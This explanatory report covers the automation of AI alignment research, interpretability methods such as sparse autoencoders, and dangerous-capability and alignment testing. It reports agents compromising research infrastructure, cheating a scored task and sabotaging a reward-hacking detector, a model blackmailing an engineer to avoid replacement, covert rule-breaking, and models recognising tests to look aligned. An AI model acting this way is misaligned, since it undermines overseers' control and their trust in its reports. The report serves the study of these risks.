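The premise that language models are not agents was reasonable when the models had only learned to predict text. Developers then trained them to act as agents, which are more useful. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its own agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service that runs programs in isolated environments during training, then restored it with many more restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

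OpenAI had expected AI research assistants to need little access to the outside world. But an agent that runs experiments has to work inside a company's research systems, where misbehavior could affect the training of later models even if the agent has no internet access.

The premise about narrow systems has not held up either. Companies use general-purpose models for research, which bring general dangers. In August 2026, OpenAI moved work on its Astra model into more secure environments after preliminary evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. A model can still be excellent at some research tasks and poor at others, but Pachocki points out that AI can become very dangerous, as well as very useful, without matching people at everything.

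Whether evaluation is easier than production depends on the task and on how much there is to evaluate. In mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organization did 3.1 workdays' worth of work for every workday of human labor. If checking an hour of an agent's work took 20 minutes, checking all of it would take a researcher more than eight hours a day. Agents still need direction. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

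Anthropic has AI do most of the checking of its AI agents. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's figures, describes two systems. One examines agents' actions before they happen, and in August 2026 it blocked about 0.002 percent of more than a billion decisions, or at least 20,000. The other reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people read roughly the 50 most urgent. Both systems look for dangerous actions, but a research result can be wrong without any dangerous action behind it, so somebody still has to check the research itself.

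### How much research AI does

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a measure of automation, but the two measure different things.

OpenAI measures how often agents succeed at the tasks its researchers give them. *The view inside OpenAI* announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An AI classifier estimated how long each task would have taken a person and whether the agent had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a follow-up from November, reported that agents completed an estimated 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23 percent in March.

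This doesn't mean that AI does 46 percent of OpenAI's research. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, and if they start handing over harder ones, the success rate can fall even while agents improve. The average also combines very different success rates. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

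Anthropic measures what share of its AI research and development Claude leads. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the measure, which uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that resembles the levels used for self-driving cars. At AL0, AI plays no part in a task. At AL4, AI leads, doing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises. At AL5, AI works alone.

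To apply the scale, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories in its most detailed tier. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level. In August, Claude led about 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February, but none of the work reached AL5.

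| Measure | Earlier | Later | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: two-to-four-hour tasks that agents finish without help | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) | AI classifier |
| Anthropic: share of AI research and development that Claude leads | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) | Claude |

Both companies rely on AI to grade AI, so a change in how the grader applies the definitions could affect the numbers. Still, an increase from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months is too large for grading alone to explain. Neither measure covers alignment research separately.

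Outside assessment is difficult too. METR examined Anthropic from the inside and found that it was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Even people who had seen all of that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. If experts find it this hard to tell how much AI is speeding up research, evaluating research may be harder than the 2022 plan assumed.

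### AI agents on an alignment problem

Anthropic tested the idea more directly in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). It gave nine copies of Claude the problem of weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's flawed labels. The copies could propose methods, run experiments, share their findings and submit results for scoring. The score was the share of the performance gap recovered, the measure Burns and colleagues had used at OpenAI.

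The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that two human researchers recovered 23 percent of the gap in a week, while the Claude agents recovered 97 percent within days.

This result is impressive, and it supports the premise that people can evaluate research they did not produce, since a score made it easy to see which methods worked. But the experiment relied heavily on that score, and some agents tried to cheat. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it had the strong model pick that answer and ignore its teacher. The best method carried over well to new mathematics problems but less well to coding. When Anthropic tried it on a production-scale Claude model, it produced no statistically significant improvement.

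Much of research is deciding what to try next, which has no automatic score. In another internal experiment, Anthropic took difficult points in real research sessions and compared Claude's choice of next step with the human researcher's. According to The Next Web, Claude matched the human's judgment 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. At OpenAI, high-level planning still made up very little of what agents wrote in August.

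### Faster research on capabilities

An agent that can find a bug in an alignment experiment can find one in any other training run, so automation also speeds up the research that makes AI more capable. Suppose that, at the present pace, dangerous AI is six years away and a way to align it is four. If automation makes capabilities research four times as fast and alignment research twice as fast, dangerous AI arrives in a year and a half, six months before the way to align it.

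In *Where does the race to automate AI research end?* (2026), Simon Lermen argues that automation will speed up AI research unevenly. In his account, more capable AI also does better capabilities research, so the process feeds itself, while oversight breaks down as the amount of work grows. Lermen concludes that this could cause an alignment failure from which people cannot recover. Lermen's preprint (2026) cites interviews with 25 leading AI researchers, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks.

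In the 2023 AXRP interview, Leike answered that companies would automate ordinary machine-learning work in any case, so his team should make sure that alignment-specific work did not lag behind. Progress since then supports his prediction about automation, but it doesn't show that alignment work has kept up.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has written at length on whether people can safely automate alignment research, offers some further comfort. If AI's research is hard to evaluate, that slows the automation of capabilities research too. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to solve the problem, because it would hold back many other valuable uses of AI. But Carlsmith cautions that mistakes in evaluation may matter less in other fields, so a solution good enough for them may not be good enough for alignment. Solutions from the rest of science could also come too late, after AI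 had begun to improve itself quickly.

### Sabotage and work that nobody can check

A misaligned model would have a reason to do alignment research badly. In an early example, the model that Anthropic trained on hackable coding tasks tried to sabotage a tool for detecting reward hacking, and people caught the attempt because they were looking for such behavior. A more careful model could choose a slightly weaker test for deception, or run several analyses and report only the one in which a method looked safe. If its successor learned from that research, the problem could grow. Anthropic, quoted by The Decoder, has described a version of this risk in which rare cases of misalignment compound, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them".

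Some critics considered the Superalignment plan circular, because researchers would need an aligned AI before they could trust its research on alignment. Leike did not think they had to trust it completely. He thought the important question was whether a smart agent could sneak something harmful, such as malicious code, past a motivated person who had help from a similarly smart AI. He was optimistic about training agents to report all the problems they knew of in other agents' work. He expected to rely largely on oversight, with interpretability and adversarial testing as further checks.

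Using an AI assistant to review another AI's work works best where faults are visible, as in code. It works less well if the assistant shares the hidden goals of the agent it reviews, or if it recognizes flaws without reporting them, as the models that Saunders and colleagues studied sometimes did.

Some alignment research may be impossible to check by experiment. Carlsmith distinguishes empirical work, which people can check by repeating an experiment, from conceptual work, such as an argument that a training method will remain safe for AI much smarter than any that exists. Testing that conclusion would require building the dangerous system. Experts have disagreed about such arguments for years, so there is no agreed set of correct answers for training or grading an AI.

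Carlsmith suggests automating empirical research first. That research could produce better ways to detect scheming and train honest models, which would make it safer to rely on AI for conceptual questions later. Leike's aims for the first step were similarly modest. He did not expect obfuscated arguments, long arguments whose flaws neither side of a debate can find, to be a serious obstacle for a while in the tasks that mattered most to him, including alignment research.

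These replies assume that AI will become good at the harder kind of work in time. Pachocki reports that current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than others. If so, AI may be able to run thousands of experiments well before anyone can rely on it to interpret the results.

### Automation at a slower pace

OpenAI's 2022 plan included nothing about pausing to let alignment research catch up. By late 2026, leading figures at both OpenAI and Anthropic had combined automated research with a deliberate slowdown.

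Pachocki wants both to steer automation so that alignment and monitoring improve along with AI, and to coordinate on slowing down until people have confidence in those measures. OpenAI still directs its research toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the next generation of AI, because Pachocki thinks a company cannot otherwise stay at the frontier. But he believes no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until there are shared safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

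In November he made a more specific proposal, which Kaplan (2026), of Anthropic, describes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Companies would adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. They would promise not to cross each limit until they had reached a particular milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. Kaplan welcomes the idea but warns that loss has drawbacks as a limit. For example, it does not reflect later reinforcement learning, so a company could stay within the limit and still make its models much more capable.

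A rule that slows one model may do little to slow a company's research as a whole. In the week after OpenAI's restrictions on Astra took effect, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, but the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the reduction.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a complete stop is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Amodei proposes legislation that includes an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which companies could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future ones. This is meant to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds one successor after another without human intervention or understanding.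 Anthropic will try a 14-day waiting period itself. It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. According to a reader's comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work.

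A waiting period partly addresses the objection about uneven speedups. Amodei's version of the rule restricts only capabilities research, so a new model could be used for alignment research during those weeks. In practice, the two kinds of research are hard to separate. Pachocki observes that most concrete progress on alignment and monitoring has been closely tied to general progress in AI. RLHF, for example, made models both safer and more useful.

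Many people in the industry support some kind of slowdown. Tim Fist and Saif Khan describe a letter in which more than 1,300 employees of American frontier AI companies ask the government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development. There is less agreement on how much time alignment research needs. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates how far each measure would delay two milestones, the full automation of AI research and the automation of nearly all white-collar work.

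| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are median estimates with wide uncertainty, and they assume the waiting period applies throughout the rapid phase of AI progress. Lifland estimates that the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues during it.

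Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and therefore an agreement with China. Amodei seems to expect that much less would be enough. Much of this disagreement depends on how well AI can do alignment research. A two-month delay would allow 20 months' worth of progress at today's pace if AI makes that research ten times as fast, but only about two months' worth if progress on the hardest questions still depends on human judgment.

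## Interpretability: from full explanation to practical tools

Most ways of checking a model, including debate and AI graders, examine only what the model writes or does, while interpretability research examines its internal computations. A reward-seeking model and an honest one can give identical answers, but the computations behind those answers should differ. Researchers first hoped to explain these computations almost completely. By the end of 2026, the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic had both prioritized more limited tools.

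### A late addition to the agendas

MIRI's research agenda, first published as *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), covers six topics, none of which is interpretability. Soares and Fallenstein did want to understand why a system could be expected to behave well, and they divided this into two questions. The first was what problem the system is meant to solve, which theorists could study immediately. The second was why a particular working system should be expected to solve that problem, which Soares and Fallenstein thought had to wait until smarter-than-human systems existed. Interpretability researchers study a version of the second question in today's models.

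"Concrete Problems" (Amodei et al., 2016) gave interpretability a single line near the end, in a list of related topics that included privacy and fairness. The entry, labelled "transparency", was about how people can understand what complicated machine-learning systems are doing. Chris Olah, who co-wrote the paper, went on to lead much of the research on this question. In 2022, OpenAI admitted that it was underinvesting in interpretability and invited researchers in the field to apply for jobs. The podcast host Robert Wiblin wrote in 2025 that the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years.

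### Features, circuits and superposition

A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer into an output. In a simple network, each activation comes from a neuron, which multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, adds up the results, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. Anyone who has the model can read all of these numbers, but it is difficult to find out what they mean.

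Mechanistic interpretability, the plan to reverse-engineer networks, has two steps. Researchers first identify features, the concepts a network represents, such as "wheel" or "text in French". They then look for circuits, which are groups of features and the weights that connect them. For example, a car detector in an image network might have large positive weights from a window detector for the upper part of the picture and a wheel detector for the lower part. Someone who knew this could predict which pictures would fool the network.

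This would be fairly easy if each neuron represented one concept. But in InceptionV1, a closely studied image network, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons stores the concepts in overlapping combinations of neurons. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, treated superposition as the obstacle to overcome before the rest of the plan could go ahead.

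Suppose a layer has two neurons but has to represent three concepts: French, computer code and law. The network could give each concept a direction:

- French: (1, 0)
- Code: (−0.5, 0.87)
- Law: (−0.5, −0.87)

A text that is French with strength 2 produces the activations (2, 0). A later layer measures a concept by multiplying each activation by the corresponding number in that concept's direction and adding the results. This gives 2 for French and −1 for each of the other concepts, and the next neurons turn the negative values into zero. If French and code are both present with strength 1, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and the layer measures each at only 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition therefore works best for concepts that rarely occur together. Someone who looked at either neuron alone would see a confusing mixture of concepts.

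### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, simpler network that researchers train to separate the mixture. It has many more units, called latents, than the layer has activations. Each latent i has a direction dᵢ, and for every input the SAE gives it a strength fᵢ of zero or more. The SAE then tries to rebuild the original activations x from the sum x̂ = Σ fᵢdᵢ. In the basic version, training minimizes

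loss = |x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes high strengths, which pushes most of them to zero, so a few latents describe each input. Researchers don't specify in advance which concepts the latents should represent.

Suppose an SAE has already learned the three directions above, and λ is 0.1. The table compares four descriptions of the activations (2, 0).

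| Description | Error | Sum of strengths | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| French 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.2 |
| French 3, code 1, law 1 | 0 | 5 | 0.5 |
| French 1.95 | 0.0025 | 1.95 | 0.1975 |

The three directions add up to zero, so "French 3, code 1, law 1" is as accurate as "French 2". The penalty favors the simpler description, but it also means that the lowest loss comes from slightly understating how French the text is. In 2024, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues reduced such distortions by choosing which latents to use separately from estimating their strengths (*Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*).

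Another version penalizes the number of active latents instead of their strengths. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that this does little to prevent latents that are active very often, which tend to be hard to interpret. This is because two latents that are each active on 10 percent of inputs receive the same total penalty as one active on 19 percent and one active on 1 percent. The researchers added a penalty on the square of each latent's frequency, which is nearly twice as high for the second pair. This largely removed the very frequent latents and made reconstructions only slightly less accurate.

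### How complete is the split?

Explaining a whole model this way works only if the model splits into parts that people can understand and those parts make up nearly all of it. Completeness is especially important for safety, because an explanation of most of a model cannot rule out deception in the rest.

Early evidence supported the first assumption. According to Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the company's researchers used an SAE in October 2023 to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer language model. By contrast, the model's median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, which meant that the rater could not form any hypothesis about what it did.

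In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that customers were using. Their largest SAE had 34 million latents. One latent was active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for pictures of it. When the researchers held this latent at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. This is good evidence that the latent affected the model's behavior rather than only correlating with the topic.

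The same study gave reasons to doubt the second assumption. The SAEs left up to 35 percent of the variation in the activations unexplained. About 65 percent of the latents in the largest SAE were never active in a large sample of text. Claude could name every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60 percent of them.

The part of a model's activations that an SAE fails to reconstruct can matter a great deal, even when it is small. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) roughly extrapolated that a model with one layer's activations replaced by an SAE's reconstruction predicts text only about as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, replied that it is hard to find the right curve for converting prediction quality into training computation. Studying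 a circuit requires replacing several layers at once, which may worsen the model's predictions further.

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped produce the answer "Austin". Replacing the Texas features with those for California changed the answer to "Sacramento". The researchers also found that the model selected rhyming words before writing the lines that ended with them. But their method gave a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours to analyze. The method also did not explain how the model determines which earlier words to attend to.

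### A practical test

Smith and colleagues tested whether SAEs were useful despite these gaps by comparing them with linear probes, a much older method that needs much less compute. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds the results to get a single score. Researchers choose the weights by training on labeled examples, so they have to know in advance what they are looking for.

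The task was to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, which are texts meant to trick a model into complying. Other prompts looked harmful but were harmless, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous request. The researchers trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other collections, which included new jailbreaks and new kinds of harmless prompts that looked harmful.

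Detectors built from a few SAE latents did worse on the new prompts than the linear probe. The researchers had expected them to do better, because a detector with fewer parts has less room to learn accidental patterns. Given one harmful and one harmless prompt from the new set, the linear probe scored the harmful one higher about 99.9 percent of the time. No single latent could fit the training data well. Detectors with about 20 latents did well on familiar kinds of prompts but clearly worse on new ones. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

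"Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not have helped much. The SAEs also lost relevant information, since linear probes trained on their reconstructions did worse on new prompts than probes trained on the original activations. Smith and colleagues could not say how much each problem contributed.

The SAEs did help improve the data. One of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts detected question marks, which worked because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers corrected this flaw before the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found such flaws with simpler methods.

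Other groups had also reported disappointing results when using sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to remove knowledge from models and steer their behavior. These reports, together with their own failed task, led Smith and colleagues to give SAE research lower priority. They suggested that the field had invested too much in SAEs, but kept them as a tool for exploring unexplained behavior.

### Pragmatic interpretability

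In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team extended this reasoning to its whole program. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends starting from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, then choosing a "proxy task", a measurable task on today's models that shows whether a method is making progress. It advises researchers to try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or training a probe, and to invent new ones only if those fail. Researchers can still follow their curiosity, but the team aims to explore for about two weeks before looking for a task to test its findings.

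The team made this change partly because of its experience with SAEs. For much of 2024, it had tried to make reconstructions more accurate for a given number of active latents. In hindsight, it could not say what a somewhat smaller error made possible.

*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) gives the example of an audit at Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0 percent of the company's alignment tests, partly because it had become much better at recognizing tests. Anthropic's researchers found a direction associated with being tested by taking the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts. When they subtracted this "steering vector" while the model ran, the rate of misbehavior rose to about 8 percent. Sparse autoencoders, which had taken far more work to develop, did no better.

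The 8 percent figure should be interpreted cautiously, because subtracting a vector may change more than whether the model represents its situation as a test. Google DeepMind calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty. It also warns that a proxy task can become a misleading target. For example, a lie detector that detects only thoughts like "I should lie now" could score very well and still miss a strategic lie.

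*Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), from the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 people worked full-time on this approach. Some researchers think it discourages people from trying to understand models. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that interpretability methods require more resources than ordinary ones but are judged by the same scores, so researchers keep the methods that improve a score, whether or not they explain anything.

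### The case for full explanation

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) is Leo Gao's personal defense of the original goal of full explanation. Gao, an OpenAI researcher, had earlier measured how a learned reward becomes less reliable as a model is optimized against it. He compared studying a model's behavior to finding a software bug by printing a few values at a time. A full explanation would be more like a debugger, which shows what the program is doing. He argued that it would also be more likely to remain useful as AI changes, because people who know why a safety method works can better predict when it will stop working.

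Gao pointed to progress on circuits. A well-known 2022 study explained how a small language model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The circuit it described had more than two dozen attention heads, the parts that move information between words. Each head had 64 channels, for a total of over 1,500, and the explanation left out the neurons. Gao's group at OpenAI later explained behavior of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. However, the group did this by training new models with very few connections, so the result doesn't show that anyone can explain an existing model so simply. Gao hoped the approach could lead to an interpretable version of GPT-1, a model from 2018.

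Gao also conceded that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of an explanation, but saw this as a reason to work toward harder tests. One reader objected that full understanding is impossible because a capable model contains far more detail than a person can grasp. Answering even one question with certainty would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the model changes the answer. Another reader argued that a model trained against a simple internal detector may learn to evade it, as with other monitors, whereas a full explanation would let developers fix the cause. This is a good reason for some people to keep working on full explanations, even if simple detectors are more useful now.

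*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) makes a more optimistic argument. Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find the original evidence for superposition, a circuit in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread a car feature over unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata thinks the team misread the circuit, because no later part of the network recombines the car feature. After ordinary improvements to the network's design, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, up from almost none.

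Language models look similar, according to Cammarata. A neuron in a modern language model can be active in a positive or a negative direction, each called a "pole". In Qwen3-32B, an open model, about 90 percent of poles seemed to have one main function, about 7 percent had two related ones, and only 2 to 4 percent were not yet understood. Many poles that appeared to mix functions had developed gradually. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

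If this is right, researchers can study neurons directly and may not need SAEs to untangle them. But Cammarata calls it a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million such neurons, so even 2 percent of the poles is more than 60,000. Even if researchers knew each neuron's job, they would still have much to learn about how the neurons work together. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work while the company was discussing acquiring or partnering with Goodfire.

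### Internal measurements in safety assessments

Anthropic's team, which had done the most to promote the reverse-engineering plan, also changed its priorities. On December 3, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favors research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes monitoring that reasoning less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Another reason is that Anthropic has to investigate real incidents, including ones where its models attacked people's computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time.

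*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that Anthropic had already used in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The tool consists of two language models. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activation. In the audit, the tool revealed cases where Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so, and the researchers confirmed their findings with other methods.

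That confirmation was necessary because nothing in the training directly rewards true descriptions. The critic of the pragmatic approach warns that the first model can describe thoughts the model under study never had. Still, AI agents with access to the tool did better than those without it at working out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026), from the University of Oxford, also suggests using natural language, since not all SAE latents correspond to concepts people can understand or use.

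Other tools read out concepts more directly. Anthropic's "Jacobian lens" estimates how activations in the middle of a model would affect its later output, and uses this to list the concepts those activations represent. The October issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes an improved version that more reliably shows the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. Researchers still use SAEs, and the June issue of *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls them a valuable tool.

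### What became of the original plan

The parts of the reverse-engineering plan have had different outcomes.

| Part of the plan | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding individual concepts inside a model | Absorbed | Researchers use probes and steering vectors in audits and monitoring |
| SAEs for exploring a model or its data | Absorbed | They are one standard tool among several |
| SAEs as a route to a complete list of concepts | Superseded | Large gaps remained, and leading teams turned to other methods |
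| Superposition as the main obstacle | Live | Cammarata disputes the original evidence |
| Tracing circuits | Live | It works for some prompts and for small, specially trained models |
| A nearly complete explanation of a frontier model | Live | Some researchers still pursue it, but no method comes close |

Nanda once hoped for a complete explanation of how a model works, but now considers the most ambitious version of that goal "probably dead", in Wiblin's words. Nobody has shown that it is impossible, and AI agents may soon be able to examine millions of neurons, which no human team could do. However, an explanation written by AI would itself need the kind of oversight that interpretability was meant to support.

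## Testing models and reading their reasoning

Researchers can also check a model by watching what it does in test situations or by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. Neither method requires looking at the model's internal computations, and neither was central to the agendas of 2014 to 2021. Testing for dangerous abilities became a priority around 2023, and reading a model's reasoning became a serious option only with the reasoning models of 2024. By late 2026 researchers had reason to doubt both methods, partly because models had become better at recognizing tests and at controlling what they write.

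### Why testing entered the agendas

Earlier researchers used tests such as DeepMind's gridworlds to compare learning algorithms. Nobody had to look for unexpected abilities, because a game-playing agent could do little except play its game. But training on text gives a language model abilities that its developers did not choose and may not notice. Hendrycks and colleagues raised this concern in 2021, and the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 made it urgent. Before the release, OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center, whose testing team later became METR, check whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources on its own. The team found in preliminary tests that it could not.

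Two months later, in *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, Toby Shevlane and colleagues distinguished dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do serious harm, from alignment evaluations, which test whether it tends to. Companies then built their risk frameworks around such tests. Google published its framework in May 2024 and had revised it twice by September 2025, according to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025).

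Evaluation research grew quickly. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* sorts it into 12 categories, whose paper counts add up to 183. The largest, with 57 papers, is red-teaming, in which researchers attack current models to see what goes wrong. Only nine papers are about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could.

### Tests for dangerous capabilities

Testers start with a threat model, an account of how someone could cause harm with the AI's help and which steps are hard without it. They then set a threshold, a level of ability at which the harm would become much more likely, and choose safe tasks that require similar skills. In 2025, Google's framework covered weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, machine-learning research and harmful manipulation.

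One kind of test measures "uplift", the difference a model makes to what people can do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63 percent (both ±13 points). Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the threshold for stronger safeguards, so it released the model with them.

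A low score means little unless the testers tried hard to get a high one, an effort they call elicitation. If a model solves two out of ten tasks with a plain prompt and six with better tools, it can solve at least six, and someone may later find a way to make it solve eight. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate passages on elicitation and on tests by outside organizations.

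### Tests for misaligned tendencies

Researchers test a model's tendencies by setting up situations in which bad behavior would help it reach a goal. In Anthropic's best-known test, Claude Opus 4 worked as an assistant at a fictional company. It read emails saying that another AI would soon replace it, and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model tried to blackmail the engineer in 84 percent of runs, even when the emails said that its replacement shared its values. The test shows that the model was capable of choosing blackmail without anyone asking for it, but the figure doesn't predict how often this would happen in real use, because Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options.

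The system card with this test was Anthropic's first to include a detailed alignment assessment. In November 2025, Google's framework had only an "exploratory approach" to misalignment, but its Argon report of October 2026 has a long chapter on loss of control, with an alignment assessment that covers cheating and overreach.

AI now does much of the testing. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* describes a version of Petri, Anthropic's automated testing tool, that gives Gemini one dilemma at a time. An automatic rater judges whether the model made the wrong choice and whether it seemed to recognize that it was being tested.

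Even thousands of good results cannot rule out rare failures. If a model behaves well in 1,000 independent tests, its true rate of misbehavior could still be about 3 in 1,000. At that rate, a model that handles 10 million tasks a day would misbehave 30,000 times a day. This estimate holds only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in use.

### Models that recognize tests

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, undermines that assumption. In a 2025 study, Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people.

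In a later version of the blackmail test, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55.1 percent of the runs where it wrote that it believed the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those where it wrote that it was probably in a test. If these rates stayed the same, testers would measure a blackmail rate of 31 percent for a model that recognized half of its tests and 11 percent for a later model that recognized nine in ten, even though both would act the same when they thought the stakes were real.

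Anthropic's comparison doesn't prove that suspicion caused the better behavior, because the runs may have differed in other ways. Apollo Research and OpenAI found more direct evidence in 2025. They trained o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and the rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13 to 0.4 percent. But the trained model said more often that it was being tested. When the researchers edited those remarks out of its reasoning and let it continue, covert actions became more common. So some of the apparent improvement probably came from the model recognizing the tests.

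In early 2026, Apollo tested Claude Opus 4.6 for Anthropic before the model's release. Apollo saw no extreme misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model's output mentioned being tested so often that Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment. It concluded that it could not learn much about whether the model was aligned without substantial further experiments. This is a serious problem for a plan that relies on testing, because Apollo specializes in such tests and did not consider good behavior in them to be good evidence of alignment.

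Capability tests have a similar weakness, since a model that recognizes a test could hide what it can do. The Argon report addresses "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance" in its section on weapons of mass destruction.

Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, for instance by basing them on real conversations, but more capable models will also notice subtler clues. Testers usually know that a model has recognized a test only because it wrote so in its reasoning. Anthropic has used interpretability tools to find cases that the model did not mention, but most outside testers can't examine a company's model this way. If models stopped writing down their suspicions, testers might mistake evaluation awareness for alignment.

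### Why written reasoning should be informative

None of the agendas from 2014 to 2021 could have included a plan to monitor the chain of thought, because they were written for systems that did not reason in words. After OpenAI trained models that did, researchers saw that reading this reasoning might let them catch bad intentions before a model acted on them.

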